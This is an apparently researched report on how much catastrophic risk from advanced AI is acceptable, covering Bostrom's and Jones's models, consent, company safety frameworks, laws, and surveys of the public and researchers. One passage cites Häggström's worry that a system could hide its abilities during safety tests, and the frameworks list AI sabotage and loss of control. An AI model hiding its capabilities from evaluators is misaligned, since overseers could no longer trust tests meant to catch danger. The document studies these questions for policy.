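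Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might develop treatments that keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would leave people with an average of 1,400 years to live. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If AI added only 20 years to the original 40, the cutoff would be 33%.

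Those figures assume that the only options are to develop AI now or never to develop it. Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research continues, and looks for the best date to develop AI. The table shows the results if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
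|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom's model makes waiting look much more harmful than it is because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces an average of 40 remaining years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of 8 billion people, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of three. Putting 0.8% into the equations behind the first row changes the best wait at a 20% risk from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the people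 alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

The last row also assumes a very high tolerance for risk. Bostrom takes its curve from health economics research. Without discounting, someone with those preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of dying immediately in exchange for doubling their remaining years. Bostrom says few people would take that bet at a 50% risk, and many would surely refuse it at a much lower risk.

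In his more detailed models, he assumes that safety research speeds up once there is a nearly finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Longer delays would make sense if other medical advances were about to extend life anyway. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

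### Future generations

The answer depends heavily on whether future people are counted. If they are, and humanity could survive for millions of years, a year's delay would remove a tiny share of the total value, while extinction would remove all of it. Suppose the delay removes a millionth of that value and the risk of extinction is 10%. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by about one in a million. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

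But concern for future people is a much weaker argument for never building AI, because they would share in the benefits. Jones tested this by giving the future more weight. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1% when AI did not lengthen lives. When AI did lengthen lives, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. He chose a discount rate that made the future with AI almost infinitely valuable, so the 91% deserves little weight by itself. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a 50% risk.

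Readers who discussed the online copy of Bostrom's paper objected to its starting point. One argued that if every earlier generation had followed the same reasoning, each would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Existing people also care about what happens after their deaths, so even a calculation that counts only their interests is incomplete if it ignores this concern.

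Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics. He also thinks governments spend far more on current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. That is true of most budgets, but it does not follow that voters would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive had a long and happy life.

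Like limits on individual risk, the Jones models treat the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and treating it as worse would lower the cutoffs.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average can also hide conflicts between people's interests. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%, and the only downside of waiting is the chance of dying before AI arrives. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by 0.06 percentage points. For a patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the delay would have to eliminate the AI risk.

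Income also affects how much risk people would accept. In Jones's first model with γ at 2, the average American would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone with half the average consumption would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice the average up to 0.8%. Bostrom concludes that a society that prioritizes the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner.

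That conclusion holds only if the gains reach them. Jones assumes the same percentage growth for everyone, but AI companies and their shareholders might capture most of it. For a farm worker whose life would hardly improve, V1 is barely above V0, so the acceptable risk is close to zero, yet the worker would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. A government could narrow this gap by committing in advance to spread the gains, for example through taxes or free access to new treatments, but the commitment would have to cover people in other countries to help most of those at risk.

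### Consent

The surgery comparison leaves out that a patient normally decides for herself whether to take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) instead imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström objects that AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

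Häggström admits that medical consent does not transfer easily. If everyone on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. Without a veto, individuals have no way to opt out, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for a collective decision, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, he goes further and suggests "consent from a solid majority of the world's population".

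When readers raised the same problem, Bostrom replied that one can work out how different choices would affect people without settling who ought to choose. A patient, after all, wants to know the odds before deciding. Defenders of rapid development can add that a ban would also affect people who never agreed to it, including those who might die while waiting for a cure.

A delay can be reversed and leaves a healthy person's chances much as they were, whereas a failed launch can't be reversed. This is a reason to require broader agreement for launching than for waiting. But no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, and even with one, a majority could still impose the risk on everyone who voted against it.

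### When nobody knows the probability

All of these formulas require a value for *p*. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Häggström's own estimate is in double digits, while the median in the large survey of AI researchers was 5%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". His own is a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other threats.

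With a cutoff of 5%, these estimates lead to opposite decisions. Averaging them would conceal a second difficulty. Jones notes that AI seems most dangerous in the same outcomes in which it transforms living standards, so an optimist about the benefits can't simply combine a very high V1 with the low *p* of a modest technology.

Risks add up when a company applies the same limit to each new model separately. If it accepts a 2% risk for each release, and those risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half. A limit therefore has to cover the whole course of development, across all companies.

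Uncertainty about the risk also makes testing valuable. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and success would make the future 5% better. The average risk is 10%, so launching now would be worse than never building. But if a year of tests could reveal which figure is right, society could launch only in the 1% case. On average, that plan is worth about 2% more than never building, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

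Bostrom found the same effect on a smaller scale when he added imperfect safety tests to his model. In one scenario, the tests lengthened the average wait by a year and a half and lowered the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In others, good results allowed an earlier launch. His model assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests. Häggström doubts this, because a system could hide its abilities during a test.

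He concludes that developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. A defender can reply that no new technology could meet this standard, and that delay also harms people. Physicists faced a version of this dispute before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Three of them examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and judged it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite, but this does not show that the remaining doubt was acceptable.

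### Risks that no benefit could justify

Some critics reject the calculation. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, but the formulas count a death from a failed launch and a death from old age equally. On this view, it is wrong for developers to gamble with other people's lives merely because doing so increases the expected years of life. Häggström considers it "morally impermissible" for companies to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

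Häggström agrees that a ban on every possible risk of extinction would forbid almost everything. He suggests that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. He does not name an acceptable figure for AI risk, but he thinks current development is far above it.

He also doesn't rely on expected deaths alone. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he takes very seriously. But he doesn't think that figure is enough to forbid the risk, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

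So a person who objects on principle still needs a threshold, and has to choose it under the same uncertainty as everyone else. But a fixed limit, like the top of the British bands, would not rise with the promised benefit, whereas the formulas let a company justify a higher risk by promising more, such as 1,400 years of life instead of 60.

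## What must a standard for AI research specify, and do today's rules do so?

A standard for AI research must specify a limit on the chance of catastrophe, which work the limit covers, who measures the risk and what happens to a project that exceeds the limit. Frontier AI companies began publishing their own rules in 2023, and some governments now require them to. Neither the leading companies nor the governments that regulate them have set a maximum probability of catastrophe.

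### The parts of a standard

A usable standard needs at least eight parts. The last column of the table fills in each part for an imaginary rule, with invented figures, to show how specific the wording must be.

| Part | What the authors must settle | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which work needs permission | Training or using any model above a set size, even inside the company |
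| Harms | Which outcomes count | Any event that kills more than 1,000 people |
| Limit | How likely those outcomes may be | 1 in 10,000 a year from all frontier AI together |
| Benefits | Whether a large benefit can justify more risk | Benefits can justify risk below the limit but never above it |
| Evidence | What proof is enough, and who supplies it | The developer submits tests, and independent evaluators with full access check them |
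| Uncertainty | What to do when the evidence is unclear | Use the pessimistic end of the estimate |
| Decision | Who gives permission | A public regulator |
| Stop | What ends the work, and what restarts it | Training stops above the limit and resumes when the regulator accepts new evidence |

A vague answer in one row can undo a precise one in another. The imaginary limit of 1 in 10,000 a year covers all frontier AI, so a regulator would have to divide it among projects, much as British officials divided Concorde's target among its possible failures. With ten projects, each could add a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If every company treated the full 1 in 10,000 as its own allowance, the total would be about ten times the limit. The outcome also depends on how the standard handles uncertainty. When estimates for a project run from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000, a company could go ahead if it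 relied on the lowest figure but not if it relied on the highest.

Benefits are harder to count than the formulas for an acceptable *p* suggest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that cost-benefit analysis suits frontier AI badly, because the uncertainty is deep and many harms have no obvious price. One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risk but which hardly anyone has tried on a frontier AI decision. Planners test each option against many possible futures and judge it by several measures of success. With this method, a company unsure whether its risk was 1% or 19% would compare launching, delaying and restricting the model in both cases, instead of relying on the 10% average.

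### Why companies measure capabilities instead of risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold a rule can use, based on computing power, capabilities or risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to know in advance but is a poor measure of danger, so it works best for deciding which models need closer study. The EU's AI Act uses it this way, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A model's capabilities are a better guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still unreliable.

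Companies have chosen to define their risk thresholds by what a model can do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and the agreed text allowed them to base these on capabilities. The practical reason for using capabilities is that testers can ask a model virology questions, whereas nobody can observe the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic. A capability threshold also lets a company avoid publishing how many deaths it would accept.

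Koessler and colleagues recommended using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is too much, then map the steps by which a model could cause harm and work out which capability would push the risk over the limit without extra safeguards. It would rely on the capability threshold day to day.

Suppose one group a year makes a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000 alone and 11 in 10,000 with a model's help, so the model adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk. If the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000, safeguards have to block that help in at least 90% of attempts. With ten such groups, they have to block it in at least 99%. The model is equally capable in both cases, so it would get the same score on a test of biology knowledge.

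A company that skips the first step cannot know what risk its capability threshold allows. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster and gave little attention to how likely one was. A threshold set this way can be too lax, but it can also be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defenses. Two years later Ziosi and colleagues found much the same problem. They add that capability tests are a poor guide to harms that don't show up in a model's performance, such as violations of fundamental rights.

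Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company that must stay under a numerical limit on risk has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until estimates improve. But a company that runs its own capability tests has a similar incentive to find that its model falls short of a capability threshold. This is a reason to have outsiders check the evidence, whichever kind of threshold a company uses.

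### What marginal risk permits

How much risk a limit on marginal risk permits depends on the baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers have chosen very different baselines, including what people could do without AI, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

Marginal risk is sometimes the right measure. If a library book already contains a dangerous recipe, removing the recipe from one chatbot protects almost nobody. European transport regulators also use a relative rule, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But their baseline is a railway or tram network that has an accident record and that the public has accepted. When an AI company uses a competitor's model as its baseline, nobody may ever have judged that model acceptable.

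A moving baseline also lets risk build up unnoticed. If each new model may be 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, ten releases at that limit would make the most dangerous model about 2.6 times as dangerous as it was at the start, without anyone breaking the rule. Also, if three companies offer models that give the same dangerous help, each can truthfully excuse its own by saying that withdrawing it would make little difference, because users would switch to the other two. Catching this requires a limit on the total risk from all the models together.

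### What four companies promise

Twelve companies now have frontier safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Companies revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's went through five versions between February and July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table covers four of the largest developers, including Anthropic, and describes the 2025 editions for the other three.

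| Part | Anthropic (version 3, 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Public models, and internal ones that pose significant extra risk | Release, and development at the "critical" level | Release, and some large-scale internal use | Development and release |
| Harms | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
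| Limit | Capability thresholds | "High" and "critical" capability levels | "Critical capability levels" | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Benefits | Considered, no fixed method | No fixed method | No fixed method | Considered, no fixed method |
| Evidence | Company risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Company tests, with outside tests when it sees a need | A safety case written by the company | Company tests, with advice from outside experts |
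| Uncertainty | Extra safeguards when a threshold is unclear | Judgment of an internal advisory group | Tests designed to give early warning | Judgment of experts and managers |
| Decision | Company leaders; board and trust approve some reports | Company leaders, with board oversight | An internal governance body | Senior managers |
| Stop | No promise to stop, but free to pause | Halt development at "critical" until safeguards exist | No release until the internal body accepts the safety case | No release at "high"; halt development at "critical" |

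The harms row is the most complete. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it doesn't specify an acceptable probability of such harm, so a reader can't tell whether a 1% chance would be acceptable.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies against established risk management and shows that their limits fall short. One company, probably Google DeepMind based on the wording quoted, received 4% for setting a risk tolerance. Its threshold for cyberattacks refers to added expected harm "at severe scale" without defining "severe". The paper recommends that companies state a maximum risk for each kind of harm, ideally as the probability of a given number of deaths or amount of damage.

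Meta's limit covers only marginal risk. If a rival's model or a public database already offers the same help, Meta's model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything, however dangerous it is. OpenAI's edition lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

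All four companies supply most of the evidence about their own products and then make the decision themselves. An aircraft manufacturer also runs its own tests, but it can't certify its own airliner. Anthropic has gone furthest toward opening the process. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, but the plan does not mention a power to stop a project.

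### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework was the first, and many other companies copied it, so changes to it matter beyond one firm. The original 2023 version required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place when a model reached a given capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

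Williams and Freund point out that the promise had an exception. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. On February 24, 2026, the company removed the implied commitment to pause.

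Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Laboratory trials with real materials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had moved slowly on safety. Some of the protections planned for later models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND says that its strictest proposed security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

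Competition was the other reason. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic believes that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

This is a marginal-risk argument, and its strength depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the world safer. The company has a large financial interest in believing that it does. Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason to drop a pause, since under a cautious rule, an unclear result would count as a warning. Anthropic did respond that way, adding safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

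The old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that it had not reached a threshold, because reaching one could force a very costly pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher, which was the threshold then in force. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked.

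Anthropic has replaced the pause with a published list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports explain why work went ahead, and they also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant extra risk. If a decision relies partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report. Since April 2026 the trust can also request outside review. Anthropic separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry.

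Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but later came to see it more favorably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep. However, they think releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been a visible breach that might have brought in regulators, while a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk and defends going ahead will attract less attention.

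Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers took the harsher view that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety commitments. Given the exception, it is debatable whether Anthropic broke its word. But Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment, and Williams and Freund note that the company failed to correct people who thought the pause was binding.

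### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

The new policy got its first serious test in November 2026. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

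In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

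On November 10 Anthropic told investors, in an amended share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. Deciding early makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and that it redacted some of its forecasts from METR's published assessment.

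The determination did not require Anthropic to stop or slow anything. The company's policy calls for fuller records of important development work, AI tools that search those records for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, and more research on security and alignment. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

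Anthropic's recommendations to the industry are much more demanding for a developer at this threshold. They include a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says the public should be able to expect this argument from every developer at the threshold, which Anthropic has now reached, but it has not bound itself to provide one. Its previous policy required it to make a similar case once a model could do a junior researcher's job.

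Eight days after the filing, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision on pauses. According to "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, so a signature is not evidence of support for a pause.

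Anthropic's filings largely support the first charge. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. This conclusion does not establish that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explained its decisions about internal models in as structured a way as Anthropic did.

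The timing of the filing also matters for who decides. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise more than $56 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. Even the trustees, who own no shares, are not accountable to the people outside the company who might bear the risk.

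### OpenAI's partial pause

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Nolan reports that OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

The pause shows that a leading company can halt some of its work without waiting for its competitors. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's framework works, because managers may have stopped the work simply out of alarm rather than because the written rule required it. Several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the "critical" level, at which the company has pledged to halt development, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had when Nolan's article appeared in late July.

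With a standard, outsiders would also have known which work had to stop and what evidence would allow it to resume. Without one, they cannot tell whether the danger had fallen enough by the time OpenAI released Astra, or whether commercial pressure had simply grown. And the trigger was an intrusion that had already happened, whereas a threshold is supposed to stop the work before one occurs.

### Laws and official commitments

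Governments have mostly made the companies' method a legal duty. Companies must publish a framework and follow it, but they still decide how much risk is acceptable.

| Rule | Legal force | Limit on risk | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Each company sets its own criteria | The company; regulators can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
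| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Binding | Each company publishes its own thresholds | The company; the state can only seek fines |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | The company |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic (October 2026) | Draft only | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request |

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a complete standard. Companies that sign its safety chapter must set measurable criteria for acceptable risk in advance and include a safety margin. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it meets those criteria. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it usually requires outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission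 has been able to enforce the underlying law, the AI Act, with fines and orders to withdraw a model. The Act still binds Meta, which declined to sign the code.

Even so, two companies could sign the code and choose limits a thousand times apart, as long as the Commission judged both adequate. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Signatories agree to assess risk during development, but mainly for models they intend to sell. OpenAI described the prototype in the Hugging Face incident as internal and never intended for release, so it could well have fallen outside these rules.

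California's SB 53 defines the harm more precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

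But "material" is not a numerical threshold, and the law gives no official the power to block a model. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a firm selling $56 billion of shares. It can't enforce a promise to stop unless the framework contains one. Anthropic now keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so California may not be enforcing the company's better-known policy.

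Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors would address the most obvious weakness of the company frameworks, that each developer checks its own work. They can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but they would need a defined limit to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

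Anthropic has also proposed a legal limit, in a confidential bill that it circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). It would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

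The word "imminent" would exclude many risks. A risk could be many times the British limit for the public, yet a judge might reasonably find that nothing catastrophic was about to happen. The bill would also require the government to prove danger, although the company holds most of the evidence. For drugs and airliners, the burden of proof is on the makers, who must show that a product is safe enough before they sell it.

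There is still a good argument for involving a court, because officials can abuse a power to block models or use it carelessly. The Trump administration had already restricted several models in mid-2026 with few published rules. Nolan reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. So the US government can hold back a frontier model, but there is no public standard for when it will do so or how a company can get the model approved. A better law could keep the court and require the developer to prove that the risk is below a stated limit.

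Few specialists expect governments to fill these gaps in time. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5% of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expect national regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035. More than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change.

### Whose acceptance counts

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable, because the decision involves weighing harms to some people against benefits to others. Technical knowledge helps estimate the risk, but it doesn't entitle anyone to accept it for everybody else. Regulators can also consult the public first, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it set its safety goals.

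Americans appear to want something similar. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents most wanted international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how very advanced AI is developed. The companies that build it came fourth. Nearly two-thirds also supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, so independent polls are a useful check.

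Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it is too fast, compared with roughly half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the reason Trump gives for refusing to slow down.

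Concern about speed was already widespread before the summer's break-ins. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% were satisfied with the pace and 2% wanted faster progress. Pew also recorded 16% who were not sure, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a large shift over the year.

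Americans' answers in two surveys fit governed progress or a slowdown better than a general ban. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In August, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that 59% favored strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

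Like AAAI's question, though, they don't show how much risk people would accept. And all of these surveys covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people a global catastrophe could kill.

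## Do AI researchers want AGI research halted?

About 70% of the AI researchers who answered the question in the AAAI survey opposed a halt to AGI research that would last until developers meet a safety condition. Two years earlier, 92% of the experts in a much smaller survey said a company should pause development if it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The two questions were about different kinds of pause, and the respondents were very different groups.

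### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then AAAI's president, chose 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field. They began in summer 2024 and published it in March 2025. AAAI invited its whole community to take a survey on the report's 17 topics, and 475 people responded. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. The survey therefore mostly reflects the views of academics, many of them North American, rather than those of the staff who train frontier models.

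In the AGI questions, 77% of respondents favored an acceptable risk-benefit profile. The Decoder reports that about 70% opposed halting AGI research and 82% wanted AGI under public control if private companies develop it. 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The 475 respondents chose which topics to answer, so these percentages are not shares of the whole group, although news reports often present them that way. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The percentages in the ethics chapter, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, are consistent with 160 people answering, or about a third. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 70% who opposed a halt were about 112 people, less than a quarter of all respondents.

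A random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so chance alone would not explain a 70% majority. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to choose those questions, and nobody knows which side this favored.

### Opposing a halt without opposing every pause

The meaning of the 70% figure depends on the condition for ending the halt, which news reports describe differently. The Decoder describes a halt until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes one until researchers have methods for "fully controlling" the systems. Full control is a stricter condition than regulators set for airliners or nuclear plants, where they accept a small chance of disaster.

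Suppose a researcher accepts the British limit on risks to the public and believes that the risk from AI is 25 times that limit. She would oppose a halt that lasts until control is complete, because she would accept some risk, so she would count as an opponent of halting in AAAI's results. But by her own standard, frontier development should stop until the risk falls to that limit.

Other researchers could give the same answer for quite different reasons:

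| What the researcher believes | What the researcher might still support |
|---|---|
| AGI is decades away | Pausing work on a current model that can help build weapons |
| Nobody can ever prove full control | A halt with a condition that developers could meet |
| Other countries would ignore a halt | An international agreement with inspections |
| Basic research is safe, but very large models are not | A limit on training the largest models |
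| The risks are small and the benefits large | No stop of any kind |

The third row may describe many people. According to RTInsights, most respondents either didn't support a halt or believed it couldn't be enforced. If AAAI's 70% includes both groups, some of the people counted as opponents would welcome an enforceable halt. The Decoder mentions only opposition, so it is unclear how many.

Support for a halt also depends on its length. A researcher might reject an indefinite halt but accept a six-month pause, such as the one the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, while another might want a halt but consider six months too short to achieve anything. AAAI also asked about AGI, not superintelligence, and a person could reasonably want to build AGI but stop before superintelligence.

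If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them preferred an acceptable risk-benefit profile and also opposed the halt. Continuing research under rules would suit this group, although their answers don't show how strict they want the rules to be. About 30% of all respondents either favored the halt or took no side. Even if only half of that 30% favored it, they would be a notable minority for a scientific society, because they would be asking colleagues to give up a line of research.

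Researchers who expect serious dangers from AI can still have a reason to oppose a halt if they also expect large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which about 41% saw both the risks and the benefits as high, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists had a mainly positive view. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

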